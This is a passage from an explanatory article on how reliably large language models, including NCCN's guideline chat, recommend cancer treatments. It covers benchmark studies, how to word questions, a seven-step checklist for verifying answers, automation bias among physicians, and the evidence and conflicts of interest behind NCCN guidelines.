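path overlap = nodes in both paths ÷ distinct nodes in either path

treatment match = 1 if both paths end at the same treatment node, otherwise 0

Suppose the oncologist's path is A → B → C → D. The two measures can then give quite different impressions of a model's answer:

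| Model's path | Nodes in both | Distinct nodes | Path overlap | Treatment match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C → E | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A → C → D | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A → F → G → D | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 1 |

The model in the last row reached the right treatment mostly through the wrong steps, so it may choose the wrong treatment for the next patient. The model in the first row made one mistake, at the end, and a doctor following the path could find it quickly.

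| Model | Average path overlap | Treatment match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.483 | 36.4% |
| o3 | 0.477 | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.419 | 35.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.455 | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.388 | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.174 | 11.2% |

The best models matched the oncologist's treatment for 44 of the 121 patients. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer didn't help, and the small drop from medium to high reasoning effort could be due to chance.

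The right comparison for the 36% is how often oncologists agree with each other. Two oncologists separately traced 11 of the records and chose the same treatment for 7 (64%). With so few records, the true rate of agreement could be from about 35% to 85%. In two of the four disagreements, the doctors differed on whether the patient's earlier care had followed the guideline. In another, one doctor had made assumptions about the patient's history, and in the last, one had made a staging error. When the team excluded the two disputes over earlier care, the doctors agreed on 7 of 9 records.

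The test was also harder in one way than an ordinary question to NCCN's chat, because the oncologists and models had to reconstruct the care the patient had received, including any departure from the guideline. A doctor usually wants to know only what to do next. The models often misjudged earlier care. They also often staged tumors incorrectly, and staging matters for almost any patient question.

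### Newer models still make staging errors

CancerGUIDE's scores are out of date because they come from 2025 models. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) more recently tested 30 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 and the newer GPT-5.6-Luna. It used the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. Each model received only what doctors knew at a given point in the patient's care. An AI judge then checked the model's answers against a list of requirements for that patient. The judge agreed with clinical experts on 80% of the ratings, and the experts agreed with each other on 84%.

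The quality of the models' decisions, scored from 0 to 100, depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 56.8 | 94.7 |
| Staging | 8.9 | 56.0 |
| Treatment | 32.4 | 94.2 |

GPT-5.1 scored 54.2 for its staging decisions but 90.0 for finding and using the relevant evidence. It generally noticed the right findings but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Typical errors across the 30 models were misjudging how far the tumor had grown into nearby structures, counting normal-looking lymph nodes as cancerous, and applying the wrong rule for combining T, N and M.

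Staging answers also tended to fail by being wrong, and treatment answers by leaving things out. In staging, 48.2% of the required decisions were wrong and 3.1% were missing. In treatment, 3.2% were wrong and 19.3% were missing. A doctor reading a treatment plan should therefore check whether it leaves anything out, such as chemotherapy during radiotherapy.

Nasopharyngeal cancer has its own staging rules, and staging may be more accurate in cancers where a pathologist measures the tumor after surgery. But CancerGUIDE reported staging errors in a different cancer, so the problem isn't limited to one. A user can largely avoid these errors by giving the chat the stage from the patient's record instead of a scan report to interpret.

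### What repeated answers reveal

Unell and colleagues ran each model 10 times on every record and found that agreement between the runs was a clue to whether the answer was right. If eight runs ended at the same treatment, for example, the model's consistency was 0.8. For GPT-5 with medium reasoning, accuracy rose with consistency (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For DeepSeek-R1 the correlation was only 0.13, so its runs could agree on a wrong answer.

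The team then trained a simple statistical model to estimate whether a recommendation was correct, based on how much repeated runs of the same AI model agreed and how much different AI models agreed. Its AUROC was 0.804, meaning that a randomly chosen correct recommendation would get a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 80% of the time. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

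If two correct recommendations are scored 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.3, there are four ways to pair a correct recommendation with an incorrect one. The correct one has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. AUROC measures only this ranking, so 0.804 doesn't mean that 80% of the recommendations were right.

The 0.804 average also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Llama's answers were so often wrong that predicting their correctness was easy, which raised the average. The strongest signal was agreement between different models, which someone using a single chat doesn't see. Without that signal, the AUROC for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.582, little better than chance.

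Models vary widely in how consistently they answer a repeated question. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of models that recommended cancer treatment, but only 9 tested this consistency. In one, on 362 patients with breast cancer, only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

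A consistency of 100% may reflect a model's settings more than its accuracy. Unell and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which allows answers to vary between runs, but a chat with a temperature near zero will tend to repeat its answer whether it's right or wrong. NCCN hasn't published the temperature for its chat, so getting the same answer repeatedly is little reassurance that it's correct.

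### Comparisons with tumor boards

The studies in the review compared models mainly with tumor boards, meetings at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a patient's treatment. The 31 studies covered 3,845 patients and appeared between 2023 and 2025. Their results ranged widely:

| Cancer or decision | Agreement with the board or experts |
|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 16% to 94%, depending on the study |
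| Prostate cancer, before treatment | 93% |
| Lung and other chest cancers | 76% |
| Cancer of the larynx | 72% |
| Sarcoma, a group of rare cancers | 20% to 60% |
| Second-line treatment of head and neck cancer | 38% |
| Invasive procedures for kidney cancer | 12.9% |

Models did best where the guideline gives a clear path for a common cancer. Konzmann and colleagues call this only a trend, because the studies also differed in their models, questions and scoring. Results for breast cancer alone vary almost as much as results across the whole table. Newer models and questions organized around the guideline account for much of the difference.

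Disagreement with a board doesn't prove that a model misread the guideline. Boards also consider frailty, the patient's wishes and which drugs the hospital can get, and the researchers often didn't give the model that information. Only 4 of the 31 studies separated serious disagreements from minor ones, so in the others a small difference in dose could count the same as the wrong kind of treatment. Only 8 kept raters from knowing which recommendations came from the model.

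*Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 151 patients whose cases a tumor board in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina, had discussed between 2020 and 2024. Each model received PDFs of the NCCN guideline and its European counterpart for the year of the patient's diagnosis, and each patient was handled in a new chat. Four oncologists, who were not told which model had written each recommendation, rated how far it agreed with the board's, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

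| Model | Average rating | Ratings of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 3.30 | 6.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.26 | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.13 | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.04 | 20.7% |

The averages are close, but the raters disagreed with Gemini and DeepSeek about three times as often as with the two versions of ChatGPT. The share of bad answers is more useful than the average to a doctor choosing a tool.

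None of the models clearly invented anything or misstated the patient's facts. Low ratings came mostly from incomplete answers, but staging and pathway errors also lowered the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek. The wording of the questions may have contributed to the staging errors. The published example question gives the tumor category, pT3b, and a negative lymph node test, but not the overall stage, so the model had to work that out. The question also asks for general treatment recommendations instead of asking about a specific decision.

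Many of the cases were fairly easy. The board had recommended surgery alone for 102 of the 151 patients, and 69 patients had only one realistic option. Differences between the models seemed larger when drug treatment was an option, but Babic and colleagues had too few of these patients to be sure.

In a study of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, ChatGPT-5 agreed with a tumor board on 70.4% of treatment decisions. Agreement rose to 91.1% when the only question was whether the patient should have further treatment after surgery or just observation. It also rose on a measure that corrects for lucky matches, which are more likely with only two choices, from 0.54 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. ChatGPT-5 was therefore better at deciding whether to treat than at choosing the treatment. It agreed with the board less often for elderly and frail patients with several risk factors.

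### Searching by stage and biomarker

A developer can make the right branch easier to find by labeling each passage with the patients it applies to. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with the NCCN colon and rectal cancer guidelines in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*. They rewrote the flowchart branches as step-by-step rules and divided the text into passages of about 256 tokens. They labeled each passage by cancer type, stage group, whether and where the cancer had spread, and mismatch repair status. ChatGPT-5 helped draft the labels, and two oncologists reviewed them.

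Cells use mismatch repair (MMR) to correct errors made when copying DNA. A tumor is called proficient (pMMR) if this system works and deficient (dMMR) if it doesn't. Deficient tumors build up errors in short repeated stretches of DNA, which laboratories report as high microsatellite instability (MSI-H). Tests for dMMR and MSI-H are different ways to detect the same problem.

The labels let the software remove passages that don't apply to the patient before it ranks the rest by meaning. For a patient with a deficient stage III tumor, it can exclude passages on metastatic disease and proficient tumors, however similar their wording. But this depends on the model identifying the patient's details correctly. If it gets the stage wrong, the filter will remove the passages that apply to the patient and keep those for the wrong stage.

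Lyu and colleagues' model, GatorOnco, searches the guideline several times as it works through a case. They trained and adjusted it on 316 patients from the University of Florida's hospitals and tested it on another 79. For 73 of the 79 (92.4%), it named exactly the types of treatment that oncologists had considered possible. The other models did this for 55 to 68 patients, but they were older open models. The treatment types were broad, such as surgery or chemotherapy, so this result doesn't show whether GatorOnco chose the right drugs. The 92.4% can't be compared with the 36% in CancerGUIDE, where a model had to find one exact treatment node.

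The full written plans were a better test. Five oncologists rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written them. GatorOnco and the doctors scored almost the same for correctness (4.09 and 4.11) and the same for safety (4.22). GatorOnco scored higher for completeness (3.91 against 3.52), perhaps because doctors write notes in a hurry for colleagues who know the case. The training data, test patients and raters all came from one institution, so the model may have learned local habits that the raters shared. The results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the labels contributed.

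### When the record lacks a fact

A model should stop when a deciding fact is missing, but models often don't. On the NCCN questions that lacked a necessary fact, the best model Zhang and colleagues tested got 24.1% fully right. Konzmann and colleagues report that models did worse with unstructured case descriptions because they failed to detect that important information was missing, such as whether a woman with breast cancer had gone through menopause.

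Newer models still have this problem. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 got 92 of 100 medical exam questions right. The researchers then removed either the correct option or the information needed to choose it, and added an option to answer that it was missing. The model still picked a definite wrong answer for 18 to 20 of the 100 questions. Real cases are probably harder in this respect, because nothing prompts the model to consider what is missing.

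Giving the model more of the record can make the problem worse. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's record didn't contain. Depending on the model, they answered anyway 9% to 30% of the time with the full record, and 1% to 12% of the time with only the last visit. A longer record has more details that look like an answer. The test rewarded only refusals, so it didn't measure whether the shorter record also made the models miss facts they needed. The safest input is probably a short summary written by someone who has read the whole record.

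### How to word the question

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how wording affects the answers. They asked all 30 models about the same patients in three ways: a broad request, a focused question about the task, and a detailed checklist. The records and scoring stayed the same. Every model's decisions scored lower with the broad request than with the focused question, by a median of 10.5 points. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the scoring list contained items that the broad request didn't ask for.

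The checklist improved the quality of decisions in 28 of the 30 models, but only by a median of 2.2 points. It also led 28 models to make more claims that the record didn't support, and 19 to follow safety requirements less well. In one case, the checklist answer reported an inflamed esophagus that nobody had confirmed and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing that the patient was still receiving it. Models may invent details when the checklist requires them to fill in every heading.

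The best question therefore gives all the deciding facts but asks for only one thing. It should include, without the patient's name or other identifying details:

1. The type of cancer, in the words of the pathology report.
2. The stage from the record, with its T, N and M categories, and whether it comes from scans or from surgery.
3. The biomarker results, including any tests that are pending or that nobody has ordered.
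4. Earlier treatment for this cancer, in order, and how well it worked.
5. The ECOG score and any condition that could rule out a treatment, such as kidney disease or nerve damage.
6. The decision at hand, such as which drugs to give after surgery.

It helps to write "unknown" next to a missing result, because the model may otherwise answer as if the patient had the most common result.

Before asking for a treatment, the user should ask which other facts about the patient determine the branch of the guideline. Models are poor at raising this unprompted, and a direct question at least tells them to identify those facts. The answer may still be incomplete, so a doctor should compare it with the choices in the Navigator's flowchart. Once the facts are complete, the user can ask for all the options, with the category of evidence, preference label and any conditions for each.

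It is better to split compound questions. "Which drugs should she have, for how long, and when should she have her next scan?" involves at least two parts of the guideline, and a search that finds one may miss the other. The user could ask about the drugs first, then how long she should take the chosen drugs, then the scans. Each new question should repeat the main facts, because a model may fail to use a detail given earlier, and SentryLine did worse on follow-up questions. Someone with two free sessions a month can ask all of these questions in one session, if the session's limit allows.

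These steps combine findings from tests of other systems, and nobody has published a test of them on NCCN's chat. They take a few minutes, and gathering the facts is useful even if the user then goes straight to the flowchart.

### A colon cancer case with a missing result

Suppose a surgeon has removed a colon tumor from a 58-year-old woman. The tumor had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall and reached two lymph nodes, but scans show no spread to other organs. She is fully active and has had no other treatment. The pathology report doesn't include her MMR status, and her oncologist has to decide on drug treatment.

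A doctor in a hurry might ask, "What chemo for stage 3 colon cancer?" FOLFOX or CAPOX would be a reasonable answer. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review article, gives these as the usual combinations after surgery for stage III disease. Both contain oxaliplatin and a fluoropyrimidine, an older type of chemotherapy drug. Because the answer would be right for most patients, the doctor would have no reason to suspect that it depends on a missing test.

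*Eastern Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference 2025* reports that about 12% of stage III colorectal tumors are MMR-deficient. It also describes the ATOMIC trial, which assigned 712 patients with such tumors to FOLFOX alone or with the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab. After three years, 86.4% of those who received atezolizumab were alive without a recurrence, compared with 76.6% of those who received FOLFOX alone. More patients in the atezolizumab group had severe side effects (71.7% against 62.1%). Doherty's list of NCCN changes is consistent with the trial's result, as it includes two atezolizumab combinations as preferred options after surgery for certain stage III colon tumors.

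If a chat treats every such tumor as proficient, its answers will be right for about 88 patients in 100 and will omit a preferred option for the other 12. A few test questions might not reveal the mistake. The branch is also fairly new. NCCN (2026), describing a session at its annual conference, said that recent trials had changed the treatment of early-stage colorectal cancer, particularly for deficient tumors. A model that relies on older training data may not reflect the change.

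A complete question would be:

> The patient had an adenocarcinoma of the colon completely removed four weeks ago and has had no other treatment. The stage after surgery is IIIB (pT3 pN1b M0), and MMR and MSI status are unknown. The patient has an ECOG score of 0 and no nerve damage or autoimmune disease. The decision is which drugs to give after surgery. Under the current NCCN colon cancer guideline, which missing facts would change the options?

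A good answer names MMR or MSI status. The laboratory can usually test for it using tissue from the operation. When the result arrives, the oncologist replaces "unknown" with "MMR-deficient" or "MMR-proficient" in the question, asks it again, and requests the options with their labels.

| | Vague question | Complete question |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Stage III, with no detail | T, N and M, which can also affect the length of treatment |
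| MMR status | Not mentioned, so the chat may assume it | Marked as unknown |
| Time of the decision | Unclear | After surgery |
| Likely answer | FOLFOX or CAPOX | A request for the MMR result |
| If the tumor is deficient | The doctor may never hear of atezolizumab | The next answer should include it |

The missing result would matter in a different way if she already had nerve damage. Oxaliplatin can make that damage worse, so her oncologist might consider a fluoropyrimidine alone. *Paradigm Shifts in Perioperative Management of Colorectal Cancer* reports that that treatment showed no significant benefit in deficient stage III tumors, though the data were compatible with anything from a large benefit to serious harm. The oncologist would still want to know about this finding before choosing a weaker treatment to spare her nerves.

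The timing of the decision matters as much as the test result. If the tumor was locally advanced and the oncologist had known before the operation that it was MMR-deficient, surgery might not have come first. According to *ASO Practice Guidelines Series*, NCCN now prefers immunotherapy before surgery for these patients, while the main European and Japanese guidelines had not yet adopted it outside trials. If the cancer had already spread to other organs, the first treatment could be immunotherapy without chemotherapy. In a trial of such patients described in *Clinical Actionability of Genes in Gastrointestinal Tumors*, the cancer had not progressed after two years in 72% of those who received nivolumab and ipilimumab, compared with 15% of those who received chemotherapy. Someone who asks only about "MMR-deficient colon cancer" could get the answer for any of these three situations, and two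 of those answers would be wrong for this patient.

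## Checking an answer before relying on it

A well-worded question makes a wrong answer less likely, but someone still has to follow the link and compare the answer with the guideline before acting on it. The checks below address the kinds of errors researchers found in similar systems, though nobody has tested the list as a whole.

### Seven checks, in order

1. Open the linked node and find each treatment in exactly the combination the answer gives. This catches merged regimens, in which the model joins parts of two options. For kidney cancer after immunotherapy, The ASCO Post lists cabozantinib plus nivolumab and lenvatinib plus pembrolizumab. If a chat offered cabozantinib plus pembrolizumab, a reader skimming the page would see both names and could miss that they come from different pairs. If the recommendation isn't there at all, the chat may have answered where the guideline is silent.

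2. Follow the path from the node back up to the diagnosis and compare every condition with the patient's record. A mismatch means the answer comes from the wrong branch, which can happen even when the model copies the drugs and labels perfectly. One warning sign is an answer that ignores a fact in the question, such as an earlier treatment.

3. Read the conditions in the node and its footnotes. This catches dropped conditions and lost footnotes, which both make an option look suitable for more patients than the panel intended. The usual sign is a footnote letter in the flowchart and no "only if" or "except" in the answer. According to NCCN's FAQ, an asterisk at the bottom of the Navigator page opens the footnotes.

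4. Compare the category of evidence and the preference label with those in the flowchart. The answer may have changed a label or given only one of the two. An answer that just calls a treatment "recommended" has probably lost both.

5. Compare the guideline's version number with the current one on NCCN's website. OncLive (2024) reported that the guideline for non-small cell lung cancer had reached version 11 by the end of that year, or nearly one version a month. If the answer disagrees with the page it links to, the chat may be searching an older copy than the one the Navigator displays.

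6. Look for options that the answer left out, both in the linked node and in the branches beside it, including any that the Navigator has hidden. A missing alternative often shows as a single treatment that "NCCN recommends." NCCN itself tells organizations that cite its guidelines to call a treatment an "option."

7. Rephrase the question and ask again, preferably in reverse: "For which patients does the guideline list this treatment?" If the reply describes a different kind of patient, the first answer probably came from the wrong branch. This check comes last because a model can repeat its mistakes, so agreement between the two answers means little.

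Omissions were the main fault in the treatment answers on nasopharyngeal cancer. The check for missing options is easy to skip because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

A gap in a guideline can be harder to notice when the guideline covers the subject vaguely than when it has no recommendation at all. Baskin, Keshwani and colleagues (2025) examined NCCN's advice on follow-up after treatment, partly to find where it was ambiguous, in *Characterizing Surveillance Recommendations From National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guidelines*. An answer that is more precise than its source is a warning sign. For example, if a guideline advised scans "as clinically indicated" and the chat answered "every six months," the link would lead to the right sentence, but the interval would have come from the model.

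### An invented answer with two errors

The following patient and answer are invented to illustrate the checks. The treatment options come from The ASCO Post's coverage of the 2026 melanoma guideline.

A 74-year-old woman has melanoma in the lymph nodes of one armpit. Her surgeon can remove it but would like it to shrink first. The tumor has no BRAF mutation, and her oncologist is worried about the side effects of combined immunotherapy. The oncologist includes all of this in the question and asks which drugs she could have before surgery. The chat replies:

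> For melanoma that has spread to the lymph nodes and can be removed, NCCN recommends ipilimumab plus nivolumab before surgery (preferred, category 1). If the tumor has to shrink first, dabrafenib plus trametinib is another option.

| Check | What the oncologist finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linked node | Both combinations, exactly as written | Pass |
| Branch | Melanoma in the lymph nodes that a surgeon can remove | Pass |
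| Conditions and footnotes | Dabrafenib plus trametinib is for tumors with a BRAF V600 mutation | Dropped condition |
| Labels | Dabrafenib plus trametinib is "useful in certain circumstances," which the answer omits | Another sign of the dropped condition |
| Version | Current | Pass |
| Other options | Pembrolizumab alone is also preferred; nivolumab, alone or with relatlimab, is "other recommended" | Missing alternative |
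| Rephrased question | "Which options apply without a BRAF mutation?" should bring up pembrolizumab and exclude dabrafenib plus trametinib | May confirm both errors |

An oncologist who stopped after the first two checks would have accepted this answer, because everything in it comes from the right page and the remark about shrinking the tumor makes it seem tailored to the patient. A melanoma specialist would probably spot the BRAF error from memory. The missing alternative, pembrolizumab alone, may matter more to this patient because it usually causes fewer severe side effects than ipilimumab plus nivolumab.

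### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that tested it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference sources, or both. Half of the physicians got the advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

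The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants used it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than no advice.

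ChatGPT gave no sources for its advice in that trial. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool closer to NCCN's chat, which retrieves passages and cites them. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease, first on their own. They then saw the tool's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

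The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study wasn't randomized, and some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

The results for wrong advice are more troubling. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the tool gave a wrong one:

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Kept the right answer |
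|---|---|
| None supported the tool's answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

These physicians had looked at the source, yet in 23 cases they believed it supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease and drug can seem to support an answer without containing the evidence for it. The same happens when a link leads to the right drug on the wrong branch. Highlighting the relevant sentences doesn't solve this, since the tool had done so in each passage.

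The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which passages seemed supportive. Some physicians may have found the wrong answer convincing for other reasons and then read the passage more generously. The physicians also couldn't do most of the checks listed above, because they saw only the selected passages, without the name of the source, and the instructions barred them from consulting anything else. NCCN's link opens a flowchart where the reader can check the surrounding branches, so a careful reader should do better.

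Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experienced doctors too, though less often. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A doctor who has had ten good answers from a chat may come to trust it in the same way.

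Other studies report much lower rates of harm. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they dropped a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial, accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations.

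Much of the difference comes from which cases are counted. The pathology rates include all the cases in which the AI was right and so could not have led anyone to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Calculated that way, the rate in the skin disease study is 2.3%, because physicians gave up a right answer for the tool's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions. But the physician was right at first and the tool wrong in only 48 of those decisions, and 17 of 48 is 35%. The 2.3% helps a hospital estimate the total harm, while the 35% is more relevant to a doctor with a wrong answer on the screen.

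*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial, in real clinics, of a chatbot that supported specialist consultations. The doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not their patients had used the chatbot, which is somewhat reassuring because it shows no sign of wholesale copying. But the comparison didn't test whether the doctors would have caught an error.

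### Whether links help or lull

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which users deferred more to an AI as its output became harder to verify. This is an argument for links, since a link that opens the right node removes most of the searching. A written explanation could also help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that such explanations let physicians verify the reasoning behind a suggestion.

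The opposing argument is that a fluent answer with a link already looks verified, so people don't open the link. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) holds that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's stated trust in AI answers even when the citations were random. Explanations also have a poor record as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm.

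Neither side has the experiment that would settle the question, in which doctors get wrong answers with and without links and researchers record who opens the links. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the worry about fluent language plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The skin disease study required physicians to rate every passage, so it can't show how many would have read the passages voluntarily.

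The evidence shows that citing a source isn't enough protection. A link helps most when the reader opens it with a specific question, such as whether the branch requires a mutation the patient doesn't have. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the errors that resulted from wrong advice larger, though it didn't make experts accept wrong advice more often. A clinic that expects doctors to check answers between appointments should allow time for it.

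The physicians in the skin disease study decided on an answer before reading the AI's, as is commonly suggested, but still gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one. For a major treatment decision, it is safer to have a colleague who hasn't seen the chat's answer trace the flowchart from the patient's facts. If the colleague reaches a different node, the two doctors can look for the branch where the paths separate.

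### When the guideline is behind

All seven checks compare the answer with the guideline. If the guideline is out of date, an answer that matches it will be too, and the answer's link will appear to confirm it.

*The lifecycle and evolution of new regimens* measured how long new multiple myeloma treatments took to be listed in the NCCN guideline, using 50 versions published from 2000 to 2021. The median was 15 months after data on a treatment were first presented or published, and the middle half of treatments took between 9 and 37 months. Some of this delay is sensible, because first results often come from small, early trials, and a panel may wait for more data. The figures end in 2021, so they don't show how quickly NCCN's panels work now.

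German cancer guidelines seem to take at least as long. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* examined 22 new treatments or other interventions that these guidelines added between 2022 and 2024. The average delay after publication was 1.7 years for recommendations based on phase III trials and about three years for those based on earlier-phase trials.

AI might shorten the delay by doing some of the panels' work. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, using a German-language guideline for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. The guideline's latest revision took from February 2024 to October 2025. In August 2025, while the drafts were still confidential, the researchers gave two models with web search the 2021 version and asked them to propose updates. The researchers then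 compared the proposals with the 30 substantive changes in the published revision.

OpenAI's o4-mini-high predicted 40.0% of the changes and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.7%, counting partial matches as half. Both found most of the prominent drug news but missed all four changes to radiotherapy. They often described modest results as practice-changing and presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard care in Germany. The OpenAI model also cited 12 studies that don't exist. It reported 11 of 13 trial results correctly in the first half of its draft but 5 of 13 in the second half.

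Both models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The guideline had also changed so much that predicting the new version was unusually hard. Still, the tendency to overstate new evidence is a particular risk for a doctor who asks a general chatbot whether anything has changed since the last NCCN version. The answer can provide leads, but the doctor has to look up each trial and approval. NCCN's chat avoids this risk by answering only from the guidelines, so its answers also leave out trials the panel hasn't considered yet.

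Knauer and colleagues had more success using the models as proofreaders. They had Gemini and the OpenAI model review 28 recently updated guidelines and checked every error the models reported. The median guideline had 16.5 errors of language or form, and most guidelines had at least one error of content. One gave a wrong formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukemia. That error could make a high-risk patient appear low-risk and change the patient's first treatment. Each guideline cost less than 50 cents to review and took 10 to 15 minutes of a person's time.

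These error counts come from other guidelines, so they don't apply to NCCN's. But any long document that experts frequently revise will contain some mistakes, and a chat that reproduces it accurately will repeat them. A dose or formula that looks odd is worth checking against the original trial or the drug's label, even if the answer matches the guideline.

### How strong the evidence is

Most NCCN recommendations aren't based on the highest level of evidence. According to *Levels of Evidence for Radiation Therapy Recommendations*, 9.7% of the radiotherapy recommendations in the 2020 guidelines were category 1 and 81% were category 2A. For pancreatic cancer, *Levels of Evidence Supporting United States Guidelines in Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Treatment* found high-level evidence for 12 of NCCN's 153 treatment recommendations (8%). The figure for ASCO's guidelines was 2 of 40 (5%), so the low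 share is probably due more to a shortage of good trials in this disease than to NCCN's methods.

Even a category 1 recommendation doesn't mean that a drug did better than the best existing treatment. Glaus, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories*, examined 110 cancer drug uses that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2024. For each group of patients, they checked whether the trial had compared the new drug with the standard of care, as defined by the German committee that assesses new medicines.

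| Type of trial | Average share in category 1 | Average share in category 2A |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the standard of care | 46% | 52% |
| Compared with something else | 40% | 60% |
| No comparison group | 3% | 97% |

The panels clearly gave lower categories to drugs tested without a comparison group. They distinguished much less between good and poor comparisons, and the 6-point difference in category 1 could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 11 points lower to 25 points higher). For example, encorafenib plus binimetinib entered the melanoma guideline as category 1 for previously untreated patients with a BRAF mutation. Its trial compared the pair with vemurafenib alone, although the German committee considered two-drug combinations the standard. Other experts might choose different comparisons, and the study excluded many drugs that the committee hadn't assessed.

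Category 2A includes both fruquintinib for colorectal cancer, which a trial compared with the standard of care, and elranatamab for multiple myeloma, whose trial had no comparison group. The chat can correctly report "2A" for both without telling the doctor about this difference. The doctor can check the guideline's discussion text and references to find out what kind of trial supports each rating.

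NCCN's experts have defended recommendations with less evidence behind them. An earlier analysis found that 44 of 113 recommendations went beyond the FDA's approvals, and it criticized the evidence for those 44. Kurzrock, Gurski and colleagues replied that the evidence was robust in *Level of evidence used in recommendations by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network* (2019). One of them, Robert Carlson, was then NCCN's chief executive, so this was a defense by insiders. But they have a point about rare cancers, where a large randomized trial may be impossible and a high response rate in a small trial may be the best evidence available.

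### Payments to panel members

HMP Global Learning Network's *NCCN Responds to Study Findings on Financial Conflicts of Interest* reports that in a 2016 study of four NCCN panels, more than 85% of the authors had at least one financial tie to industry. Most of the ties were general payments, such as consulting fees and meals, and nearly half the authors had received research payments.

Under NCCN's disclosure policy, a person cannot serve on a panel if their conflicting interests reach $20,000 from one company or $50,000 a year in total. The limits include the interests of a spouse, partner or dependents, but exclude research money paid to the member's institution and fees for speaking at accredited educational events. A member can therefore lead a well-funded company trial and remain below the limits, although NCCN bars a trial's national lead investigator from voting on the drug. NCCN's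 *Firewall Policy* allows outside money for distributing the guidelines, but not for writing them.

Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest*, checked how well NCCN enforces the limits by matching panel physicians for the 20 most common cancers with records in Open Payments, a US government database of company payments to doctors. They counted each physician once for every panel they served on. In 2017, 29 of 531 (5.5%) appeared to exceed a limit. In 2020, 3 of 554 (0.5%) did, but industry payments to doctors fell generally during the pandemic. The largest total for one panelist in a single year was $561,856, in 2016.

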